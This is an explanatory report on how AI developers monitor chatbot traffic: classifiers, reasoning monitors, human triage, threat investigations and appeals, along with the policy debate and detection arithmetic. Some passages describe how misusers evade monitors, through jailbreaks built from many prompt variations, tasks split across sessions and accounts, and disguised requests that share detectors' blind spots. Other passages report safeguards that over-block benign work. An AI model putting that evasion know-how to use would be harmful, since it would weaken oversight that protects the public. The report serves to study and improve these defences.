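# Human review of flagged chatbot conversations: what it can detect and what it costs

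## How a flagged conversation reaches a human reviewer

Companies that run AI chatbots forbid some uses, such as developing weapons, running covert political campaigns and planning violence. To enforce those rules, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and others use software to scan users' messages and the models' replies. The software flags conversations or accounts that may break the rules. People then read some of the flagged material. They can dismiss the flag, warn the user, close the account, hand the case to a specialist or, in rare cases, tell the police.

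Anthropic, the company behind Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Some of these bans may not require reading any conversations, because Anthropic also closes accounts that break its rules on which countries it serves. The total does not separate bans that a person decided from those that software decided alone. Software probably decides most of them, because reading every case for five minutes would take roughly 650 people working eight hours a day, weekends included.

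### From the message to the flag

A user might ask a chatbot how to rescue a failed experiment with a respiratory virus. The request is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves good and harmful ends. A vaccine laboratory needs the answer, and someone building a weapon might need it too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the GPT-5.6 models in July, includes this kind of help among the things OpenAI restricts and describes what happens in the first seconds after such a request.

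First, a classifier, a fast model that uses little compute, sorts the exchange only by topic, checking whether it touches on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or neither. Some of OpenAI's classifiers use the text, while others use the chatbot's activations, the numbers it computes internally while composing an answer. Any exchange on these topics goes to a reasoning monitor, a slower language model that checks it against a written policy. The monitor assigns the answer a threat type from a list and blocks it if that type is high-risk. For the two more capable models in the family, a suspicious pattern of activations can also pause an answer partway through while a separate automated check runs.

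Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. Several run at once, each looking for one kind of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that if a classifier flags a user who seems to be producing spam or malware, the software can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing guidance that the model receives along with the user's message. The software stops the answer altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

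Recall and precision measure how well a monitor sorts conversations. Recall is the share of real misuse that it catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are real misuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 conversations in every million involve real misuse, a base rate of one in 10,000. If a monitor flags 1,000 of those million conversations and 80 are real misuse, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, and a person or another system has to dismiss the other 920. OpenAI reports a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity for the GPT-5.6 monitors, on a deliberately difficult test set.

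Two cruder tools, hash-matching and blocklists, run alongside. Hash-matching turns an uploaded image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known child abuse images. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images. A blocklist is a list of other items to check for, such as words or web addresses. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says, for example, that Anthropic and its search provider act against particular addresses in Claude's web search. Both tools detect only items already on a list, so neither would help with the virus question.

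Users can also flag conversations. On a social network, the person who reports a threat is often its target. In a private chat with a model, the user is the only person present and is unlikely to report their own plans, so user reports mostly concern bad answers and material that others have shared. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, staff read the report and may change the category the user chose or close the report without action.

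People who report a chatbot's answer may get no reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in September 2025, when the campaign group reported 20 harmful ChatGPT answers from an account posing as an Irish 13-year-old's and received one reply in two weeks. Someone may still have read the other 19 reports, because OpenAI promises to tell people the result only "as appropriate", according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

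### From the flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026), which deals mainly with violence, gives the fullest description of the next step. After software flags an account or conversation, trained staff assess the exchange itself, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses people because automated systems can detect a worrying signal while missing intent or nuance. The reviewer may find a breach of the rules or a sign that the user could commit violence, escalate the case for closer human review, lower its priority or dismiss it.

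Read literally, that description means a person looks at everything the software flags. OpenAI commits to less in its other documents. On its moderation page, updated six days later, OpenAI writes that its team "may review flagged content". In the July system card, it writes that accounts that cross a risk threshold in biology or cybersecurity may get "deeper automated review and, in certain cases, manual review". Every flag for violence may reach a person while most flags for hacking do not. The three documents are consistent with this but do not establish it.

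Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud, gives more detail on how the review queue forms. Its software scores each customer on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of them, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. One common method is to send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works.

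A sample of the suspicious exchanges then goes to a second AI model. According to Microsoft, one of its employees reads an exchange only if that model is not confident enough in a complicated case, or if automated review is unavailable. Google also uses software first to check the projects that developers build on Gemini. If a project "consistently exhibits suspicious activity", authorised staff may review it and confirm or correct the software's judgement, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

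In systems like these, human reviewers see only the conversations that remain after software has sorted the traffic two or three times. This sorting makes persistent offenders more likely to reach a reviewer. A single question about a virus culture, from an account with a clean history, gets a low score under Microsoft's method and may never reach a person.

The triage reviewer does not always decide the penalty. According to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, in 2024 staff usually made the individual findings that could lead to a closed account, while an automated system counted each user's violations and sent the warnings.

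If the reviewer does not dismiss the case, the mildest result is a warning. Google may write to a developer to ask what the project is for, then limit or suspend access. It closes the account as a last resort. Microsoft usually gives business customers a chance to explain or fix the problem first, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. For dual-use work, OpenAI can also invite the user to apply for a programme that gives vetted researchers wider access, which might suit the virologist in the example.

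A ban at OpenAI takes effect immediately. The company may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. A referral, in which the developer voluntarily reports a user to the police or another authority, follows a further, more thorough investigation. OpenAI makes a referral when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others. US law, by contrast, requires OpenAI to report child abuse images, and these reports are far more common than referrals. OpenAI made 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

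### Clearing a queue, investigating an actor, hearing an appeal

"Human review" can mean any of three jobs, and they call for different evidence.

| | Clearing a queue | Investigating an actor | Hearing an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A flag or a user report | An escalated case, an odd pattern or an outside tip | A complaint from a banned user |
| What the person sees | The exchange, the conversation around it, often the account's history | Many sessions and linked accounts, activity data, open sources | The earlier decision and whatever the user adds |
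| What the person settles | Does this break the rules, and is it urgent? | Who is doing this, how, and with which other accounts? | Was the decision right? |

Anthropic describes the second job in most detail. Its *Threat Intelligence* lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Leads come from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Investigators work out what the actor was doing and, if the evidence allows, who it was. They ban the accounts, use what they learned to strengthen the classifiers and policies, and share some of it with governments, other companies or the public.

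Anthropic's account differs from OpenAI's April text mostly because it describes a different job. OpenAI's text follows a case from the flag to the penalty and the appeal, and focuses on whether a user may hurt someone. Anthropic's follows an actor, focuses on who is behind the activity, and treats the ban as the fourth of six steps. Each company does some of what the other describes. OpenAI already had investigators searching for fraud in 2024, and Anthropic has an enforcement team that handles ordinary violations. The difference that remains is that Anthropic's investigators can start from a tip or a post on a hacker forum, without a flag.

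The extra evidence can connect requests that look harmless on their own. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an espionage group that used Claude to register web domains, send phishing emails and rebuild its malware each time security software caught it. A threat report is a developer's published account of misuse that it found and stopped. A reviewer working through a queue might see only one of the group's requests, to set up a mail server, which looks like a routine technical job. Anthropic's investigators put the sessions together, counted more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and identified a Russian-speaking operator by an online handle. They then compared their findings with public reporting on a known Russian group.

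Investigators at Anthropic also look for unusual spikes in an account's activity. For some risks, they can use software-generated summaries, first of single interactions and then of whole accounts. Anthropic uses this method to find behaviour that looks harmful only when many interactions are viewed together. The standard example is an influence operation, a deceptive campaign to sway opinion that hides who is behind it, in which any one comment may look like an ordinary post. Linking several accounts to one person usually also requires payment details, device data or network addresses. Neither company says in its outline of its workflow which of these records its staff can open.

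An investigator also tries to judge uplift, or how much more harm an actor can do with the AI system than without it. Anthropic divides uplift into speed, scale and depth. One extortion crew in the September report copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. The investigator has to judge how long the crew would have needed without them.

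Work this detailed covers few accounts. For a study of cyber misuse, Anthropic summarized the activity on each of 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts. By comparison, Anthropic closes millions of accounts in half a year.

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals from banned users in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals. This percentage can't be used as the error rate for all bans, because many wrongly banned users will not appeal and some rightly banned users will.

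Unlike the triage reviewer, the person hearing an appeal has the user's own explanation. OpenAI may take new information into account and reverses the penalty if the appeal succeeds. In its report on 2024, OpenAI said that a human agent reviewed appeals against closed accounts. In its April 2026 text, it promises a review but doesn't say who or what carries it out. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, users of Google's own AI products can also appeal, through a link in the notice restricting their account.

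### Why the reading comes after the answer

A chatbot starts to answer within seconds, too fast for a reviewer to read the exchange, look at the history behind it and judge it fairly. Software therefore has to do any real-time blocking, such as stopping the virus answer from reaching the user. A reviewer who opens the case an hour or a week later can only affect what the user does next.

There are exceptions. OpenAI says that when its classifiers flagged a possible child abuse image in 2024, the company took the image down first, and a human moderator then decided whether to remove it permanently.

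Late review also has a benefit, because some misuse does not yet exist when the chatbot first answers. An attacker may spread a task over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic makes this argument in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

OpenAI gives another reason to think that a late review is often soon enough. A novice trying to make a biological weapon would probably need help repeatedly as steps failed, so a ban partway through would still get in the way. OpenAI is therefore less worried about any single answer that gets past one layer of defence. This reasoning holds for long projects, but it is much weaker if one answer is enough, and it hardly applies to a user who reveals a plan to attack someone without wanting help. Review can then help only if someone reads the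 conversation before the user acts.

Reading a conversation later also requires that someone has kept the text. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store the content of a customer's exchanges after processing them. A bank might insist on this before letting staff put client records into a model. Under this arrangement, OpenAI's employees see only the category and severity of an alert, according to the company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Images of suspected child abuse are the exception.

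Anthropic, by contrast, began requiring 30 days of data storage for its most capable models in June 2026, including for customers who previously had zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small set of approved reviewers can open flagged content, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Many regulated businesses found the rule hard to accept. In September the company announced a substitute in which the data stays in storage the customer controls and flags go to the customer's own staff. Anthropic still holds that human review helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, but under this arrangement the reviewer need not work for Anthropic.

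At Google and Microsoft, human review also depends on the customer's contract. Google by default exempts cloud customers who have negotiated a master agreement, but not those on its standard online terms. Microsoft can turn off human review for approved customers, though automated checks may continue, and it warns that detection may then be less accurate. The same question about a respiratory virus can therefore reach a reviewer at the developer if it comes from a personal account, but only a compliance officer at the user's own company, or nobody, if it comes from a corporate one.

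## The main views of what human review is worth

Whether it matters that nobody at the developer reads a corporate user's question depends on the benefits and drawbacks of reading it. Developers, governments, victims' families, privacy groups and labour researchers disagree about this, partly because some focus on whether a reviewer can judge a conversation correctly, some on what the company does next, and others on what happens to the people who write the messages or have to read them.

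### People can judge context and intent

OpenAI's case for human reviewers is that software can miss what a user means. OpenAI notes in its April 2026 text on violence that people bring up the subject in fiction, history and politics, and that some write about it because they are frightened. A trained person can read back through the conversation and decide why the user raised it.

The argument for human review is strongest for threats that follow no pattern. A user who is planning an attack may never tell ChatGPT all three of the target, the means and the timing. A rule that required all three before anyone called the police would miss that user, so OpenAI keeps its referral criteria flexible and has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. But a language model can apply flexible criteria too, and OpenAI's reasoning monitors already check exchanges against a written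 policy. The argument therefore depends on whether people still do this better than the software, and OpenAI's text includes no figures on that.

Anthropic makes a related claim for its investigators in its September 2026 threat report. Skilled actors can hide their purpose in requests that look beneficial, but anyone who analyses those requests together and in context may find "clear warning signs of misuse". Anthropic also values what its staff learn, because AI companies see uses of their models that governments do not. Early knowledge of a worrying research programme could inform policy or, in extreme cases, help the police. On this account, an investigation can be worthwhile even if the user is banned too late to stop the research.

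### In technical fields, check the user instead

The same report contains the best argument against relying on such judgement. Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for dual-use biology and concludes that in such highly technical areas "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user".

A reviewer cannot be sure of a dual-use request's purpose from its content. A user who states a harmful purpose is probably unsophisticated, because a careful one would give a respectable reason and hide the harmful one. The user may not even know the real purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Even a reviewer who knew what such a researcher was thinking would find no intent to harm.

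A filter that works on content alone will block some useful science, let some dangerous work through, or both. To address this, Anthropic offers the most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted user programmes, which check who people are and where they work before giving them access. OpenAI takes a similar approach by giving vetted researchers wider access.

Anthropic draws this conclusion about classifiers, and it only partly applies to human reviewers. A triage reviewer who sees only the text faces the same ambiguity as the software. An investigator can look up the laboratory or notice that the user is disguising their location. Anthropic can therefore hold both that technical requests conceal intent and that context gives warning signs.

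Timing is another argument for verification, although Anthropic does not make it here. An identity check comes before the first question, whereas even a reviewer who reaches the right verdict cannot take back a protocol that the user has already copied. But the Soviet example also shows a weakness in verification, because a state weapons programme can employ real scientists at real institutes, whose credentials would be genuine. Anthropic therefore also wants providers to retain data, so that they can find misuse after granting access.

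### A company that reads a threat must act on it

OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user's account over violent messages but did not tell the police. Eight months later, in February 2026, she killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school that day have sued OpenAI, alleging that it made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The province has also sued (Moon, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit From British Columbia Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

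Their strongest argument rests on what the company knew. A telephone company that carries a threat without listening to it has nothing to report, but a developer whose staff have read the threat and thought it serious enough to close the account knows something that the police do not. Closing the account keeps the person away from the chatbot but does not protect anyone the person might attack.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold at which every AI company must report users who are planning violence, and consequences for companies that don't, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, who wrote after meeting OpenAI that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake".

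OpenAI rejects the legal part of this. It has asked the courts to dismiss the suits, in which victims and their relatives accuse it of negligence and of aiding and abetting the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, OpenAI argues that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. That argument concerns existing law. OpenAI already chooses to report imminent and credible threats, so the open question for legislators is who should set the threshold for reporting.

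Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, thinks an independent body should assess flagged conversations instead of the company. In *OpenAI's safety pledges after Tumbler Ridge aren't AI regulation* (2026), he argues that a "human in the loop" is only as accountable as the institution around that person. If a private firm writes the criteria and nobody outside can check them, more referrals to the police just mean more unaccountable decisions. He wants Parliament to define the threshold for referring conversations to the police, with advice from mental health professionals, privacy experts and the police. The independent body's staff would need the training to distinguish someone who has violent thoughts from someone who means to act on them.

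Canada's Bill C-34, as introduced, asks for less than this on reports to the police. Companies would have to describe any protocols they have for escalating a risk of death or serious injury, and publish how often they notify the police, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. A new Digital Safety Commission could audit them, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. Under the bill as described, each company would still set its own threshold, but outsiders could find out what it was.

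### Reading private conversations is itself a harm

Privacy advocates start with how review affects users who have done nothing wrong. The legal scholar Theodore Christakis observes that chatbots "feel private but are not governed by anything resembling professional secrecy", in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, compares a chat log to a handwritten diary and gives "how to escape an abusive relationship" as an example of what people ask. Someone who fears that others will read that question may never ask it. That person goes without an answer even if no reviewer would have opened the conversation, and having discreet, well-trained reviewers does little to prevent this.

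EFF is mainly concerned with the police, and wants them to obtain a warrant for each search. It also warns that if a company stores a lot of data about its users, the police and private litigants will eventually seek it. For example, a divorce lawyer could request text that a developer kept so its reviewers could look for people building weapons.

Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman (2026) in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* that once governments can demand personal information, they will always find another reason why the public good requires it. Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that some users voiced the same fear in August 2025, when OpenAI disclosed that it might refer conversations to the police.

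The law professor Michael Geist argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that a duty to report what people tell a chatbot would presumably extend to nearly everything they write, since emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage also pass through some company's computers. Anyone who would object to Google's staff searching emails for signs of violence, but accepts the same review of chatbot conversations, has to explain the difference. One possible answer is that a chatbot replies and might help with the plan, though this is a better reason to review requests for help than to review confessions.

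Penalties could make the intrusion worse. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues this in an Epoch Times article, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. The bill would require companies to interrupt a chat when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to refer the user to a suitable crisis service, which Neilson thinks could include the police. A company can find those chats only by examining a vast number of lawful ones. If it also faces fines of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, it has a strong incentive to refer doubtful cases to the police. The sociologist Mike Zajko told BetaKit that officers lack the expertise to evaluate much of this material, which includes messages from people with mental health problems.

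Few of these critics want companies to stop monitoring conversations altogether. Geist found OpenAI's process, as he had heard it described, "quite reasonable", and asks first for published standards and yearly totals of reports to the authorities. Taylor Owen, who advises the Canadian government on online safety, accepts that the privacy concerns are legitimate but points out to Osman that companies already monitor conversations, though no law requires it. That monitoring would continue if a reporting law were defeated.

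### The work injures the people who do it

The labour view is that any account of what review is worth must include the injuries to reviewers, so a developer that counts only the attacks it prevents overstates the value of review. Brandusescu (2025), in the Balsillie Papers, a Canadian policy series, describes content moderation as extremely harmful work. Moderators go through traumatic text and images for hours at a time, for very low pay and without support for their wellbeing. Their decisions improve AI systems, but they receive none of the benefits.

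Better software may not solve this, because a classifier that removes more false alarms leaves reviewers with fewer items, but a larger share of them will be real threats or abuse. Fewer people might then do the work, with each of them seeing more of this material.

Brandusescu writes about content moderators in general, including those who worked for Sama, a Meta contractor in Kenya. A biologist who works for an AI company investigating weapons research probably has a very different job. The argument applies most directly to people who review queues of violent or sexual material, and how far it applies depends on who employs them and on what terms.

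### Which of these views fit together

Most of these views are compatible. Anthropic combines contextual investigation with verified access, and the two cover different risks. Checking credentials makes sense for virology because few people need the most dangerous knowledge. It would do little about violence, since someone whose identity has been verified can still plan to attack a school. Someone could therefore consistently favour both verification for biologists and a legal duty to report threats.

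The labour view is compatible with all the others, because a company can value its reviewers' judgement and also pay them properly. Labour and privacy advocates might both welcome a system in which people read fewer conversations, though privacy advocates would still object to the software that scans the rest.

Some supporters of regulation share the privacy advocates' worries. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, wants Canada's online safety law to cover chatbots, but told Osman that the government would have to define any threshold very narrowly. Bélisle-Pipon wants binding rules on reporting, but describes OpenAI's new pledges as surveilling users instead of regulating AI. He fears that the most vulnerable people will stop confiding in chatbots, though he notes that nobody has studied whether they do.

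A US bill described by EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, would stop companies from giving the police access to chat logs without a warrant. Unless the bill makes an exception for emergencies, it could forbid the report that Eby wants to make compulsory, because the police cannot seek a warrant for a threat they have not heard of.

Verification also conflicts with privacy, because users have to give up their anonymity before they ask anything. An analysis published by the California State Assembly describes a bill that would make review happen earlier. After a credible expression of crisis, a chatbot would stop answering until a human moderator had read the message in context. This would address the complaint that reviewers arrive too late, but a stranger would read some of the most painful things a user ever writes, and moderators would have to be on duty at all hours.

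### The questions of fact that divide them

Beneath these positions lie four questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. Can developers find rare misuse at all? If most real cases never reach a reviewer, it matters little how well reviewers understand context, and users give up their privacy for very little safety.
2. Can a reviewer recognise misuse on seeing it? OpenAI's faith in context and Anthropic's doubts about technical intent could both be right, since a weapons project, an influence operation, a jailbreak attempt and a threat leave different traces.
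3. Does anyone act on it? The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs locate the failure here. So does the Canadian minister Marc Miller, who called it "fundamentally a human error", according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. If they are right, better detection would not have helped.
4. Can developers lower the costs? OpenAI says that it limits what reviewers can open and binds them to confidentiality. If such limits work, and if reviewers get decent pay and care, many of the objections become conditions on how companies should run review.

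Evidence cannot settle part of the last question. Someone who believes that reading a private conversation wrongs its author, whatever the outcome, will not change their mind because the reviewer was careful. A parent whose child died after a company read a warning will not accept that the company's restraint protected other users.

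## Whether reviewers can find rare misuse among so many conversations

Most people who talk to a chatbot mean no harm, which makes the few who do hard to find. Even a filter that rarely makes mistakes will flag more innocent people than guilty ones if it checks enough innocent people. Doctors face the same problem when they screen a mostly healthy population for a rare disease.

### An illustrative calculation

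Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with one chatbot, and 100 of these involve serious misuse, a base rate of one in a million. If reviewers spent five minutes on each conversation and worked seven hours a day, the company would need about 1.19 million reviewers to read everything.

Instead, a classifier scans every conversation. It flags 90% of real cases and 0.1% of harmless conversations, which comes to 90 of the 100 real cases and about 100,000 harmless conversations. The company now needs about 1,190 reviewers. Each reads 84 conversations a day and comes across a real case about once every 13 working days.

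A reasoning monitor then checks the conversations the classifier flagged. It keeps 95% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 86 real cases and 1,000 false flags, which 13 people can read in a day.

| | Real cases | Harmless conversations | Share that is real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% | 1.19 million |
| After the classifier | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% | about 1,190 |
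| After the monitor | about 86 | about 1,000 | 8% | 13 |

The classifier misses ten real cases, and the monitor misses four or five more. The ten that the classifier misses never reach the monitor or the reviewers, so the company could learn of them only by other means, such as a tip or a later conversation that the classifier does flag.

The number of reviewers needed depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms. If the monitor flagged 5% of harmless conversations instead of 1%, the company would need about 61 reviewers instead of 13. If the rate stayed at 1% but misuse were ten times rarer, the company would still need 12 reviewers, but only about one in 118 flagged conversations would involve misuse.

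### When two filters make the same mistakes

The calculation multiplies the two sets of rates together. This is correct only if the monitor's errors are independent of the classifier's, which is unlikely. If the classifier flags a novelist's poisoning scene because of the chemistry in it, a monitor trained on similar examples may flag it too. If the monitor kept 20% of the classifier's false flags instead of 1%, about 20,000 would remain and the company would need about 240 reviewers.

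Shared misses, by contrast, do no extra damage when the monitor reads only what the classifier has flagged, because the classifier has already missed any request that both would miss. They matter when a developer relies on one filter to catch what the other misses. Suppose both filters read every conversation and either can raise a flag. If the classifier misses 10% of real cases, the monitor misses 5%, and their misses are independent, one real case in 200 escapes. If the classifier also misses everything the monitor misses, one in 20 escapes, which is ten times as many.

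OpenAI's figures suggest that this overlap is large. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that, in biology, the system recognised 87.7% of dangerous prompts and 89.7% of dangerous answers, with an overall recall of 94.8%. OpenAI does not define "overall", but it presumably counts a conversation as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer, because the overall figure is higher than the other two. If misses on prompts and answers were independent, overall recall would have been about 98.7%.

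The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where recall was 74.9% for prompts and 79.8% for answers. If the misses had been independent, overall recall would have been about 95%, but it was 80.6%. This suggests that checking the prompt as well as the answer added almost nothing, which makes sense if the same software reads both and disguised requests usually get similarly disguised answers.

Developers can reduce the overlap between detectors' errors by using detectors that work in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes tests of small detectors called probes, which read a model's activations, and of separate classifier models that read the text. On jailbreak attempts, the errors of a probe and a text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers. OpenAI trains its models' refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, so that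 the two safeguards are less likely to fail together.

A filter is more likely to catch someone who returns to the chatbot. If a classifier has a 30% chance of catching each conversation and a user needs ten of them, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one, assuming its errors are independent. But a user who finds a disguise that works can use it all ten times, and the chance of detection then stays close to 30%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists attackers who spread a job over several sessions and accounts as a threat, so OpenAI assesses cyber risk for whole operations and not just for single requests.

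### What the developers have measured

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published its monitors' recall but not their false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above with real numbers or work out how many false flags reach a reviewer.

The recall figures also depend on which examples OpenAI chose. Its test set combined borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that it had not seen in real use. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. Because the examples are difficult, the monitors may do better on ordinary misuse. But OpenAI had already picked out the real conversations, so the test leaves out misuse that nobody has noticed, and the monitors may do worse on that. The published figures are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

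In a smaller test, red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, attempted six tasks related to novel biological threats. The GPT-5.6 safeguards detected 93.5% of their key prompts. This is encouraging for detecting kinds of misuse that have not happened yet, although OpenAI calls the result early.

OpenAI built its test of GPT-6 Astra's monitors in the same way, and found that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's. OpenAI also reports an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that covers both kinds of error. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. Astra also refused 4.7% of benign requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

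SecureBio tested the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so its figures do not measure how many flags a reviewer would receive. Measured detection rates also depend heavily on who decides what should be blocked. OpenAI's monitors recognised 94.8% of the dangerous biology in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6, but the same generation of safeguards stopped only about two-thirds of what SecureBio wanted stopped. SecureBio noted that the answers that got through varied widely in risk, so some may have been harmless.

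Anthropic's research has better figures on harmless conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that adding an early version of the company's text classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. Most of these were probably false alarms, because serious misuse is rare. At that rate, 100 million conversations would produce 380,000 extra refusals. A sample of 5,000 almost certainly contains no misuse that occurs once in a million conversations, so the researchers had to measure detection separately, on jailbreak attempts.

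The worked example uses the same 0.1% rate as *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where the researchers set the rate themselves. They adjusted each system until it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and then compared how many attacks succeeded. A developer can adjust almost any filter to reach 0.1%, so the important measure is how much misuse it still catches at that rate.

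Anthropic has accepted more false alarms for its newer models. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that the model's classifiers will keep blocking some benign or borderline uses "out of an abundance of caution". They wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a rate of about 5% at which Fable 5's safeguards sent users back to the weaker Opus model. He wants Anthropic to cut this to 1% and then 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

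The 5% includes both correct and mistaken triggers of the safeguards, but it is still useful for comparing automatic blocking with human review. Sending a request to a weaker model gives the user a somewhat worse answer, while sending a conversation to a person takes up several minutes of work. A company that sent 5% of 100 million daily conversations to people would need almost 60,000 reviewers. Developers can therefore set blocking to trigger much more readily than review, and the false-alarm rate of one should not be used as an estimate for the other.

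OpenAI has made a similar choice. It says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, but cause some friction for harmless users. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned that the system might also stop legitimate work that has no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It did not give a rate for either problem.

The base rate is also hard to measure. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used software to label the results. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. This is the rate of bad answers from the model, not of users with bad intentions. OpenAI also cautions that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. In the worked example, a company that estimated misuse by counting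 the classifier's flags would report about 100,000 cases a day when the true number was 100.

### Bans and appeals

The figures below come from the January 2026 and July editions of Anthropic's transparency page. The last two rows follow from the others.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
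| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |

Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026 or become more willing to admit them. The mix of bans may also have changed. For example, a user banned for seeming to be in an unsupported country might get the account back by proving otherwise, which would not mean that anyone had misread a conversation.

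The number of wrongful bans in the first half of 2026 is very uncertain. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, there were about 42,000. If bans were mistaken as often among people who did not appeal as among those who did, there were about 1.2 million. People who open accounts to send spam have little reason to appeal, which would make the true number lower than 1.2 million. Both estimates are also imprecise because some appeals concern bans from the previous half-year and the people who decide appeals make mistakes.

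None of this helps measure recall, because a user whose misuse went unnoticed has no ban to appeal. OpenAI's European figures are no easier to use, because they include more actions than cases. OpenAI explains that it may take several actions over one piece of content, such as removing it and closing the account, and counts each separately.

### How well people judge what reaches them

The calculation so far assumes that a reviewer who opens a real case will recognise it. Neither of OpenAI's system cards gives an accuracy figure for manual reviewers. The best evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of screening.

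People often disagree about the same text. For *Ex Machina* (2017), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon asked paid online workers whether comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages contained personal attacks. The workers' agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Trained staff with a detailed policy would probably agree more often. But a personal attack is usually visible in the text, whereas a reviewer of chatbot conversations may have to decide whether someone means what they wrote. Some bans may be overturned only because two reasonable people read the same conversation differently.

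People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in a hundred contained one, they missed 30%. The volunteers gave up sooner when they seldom found anything.

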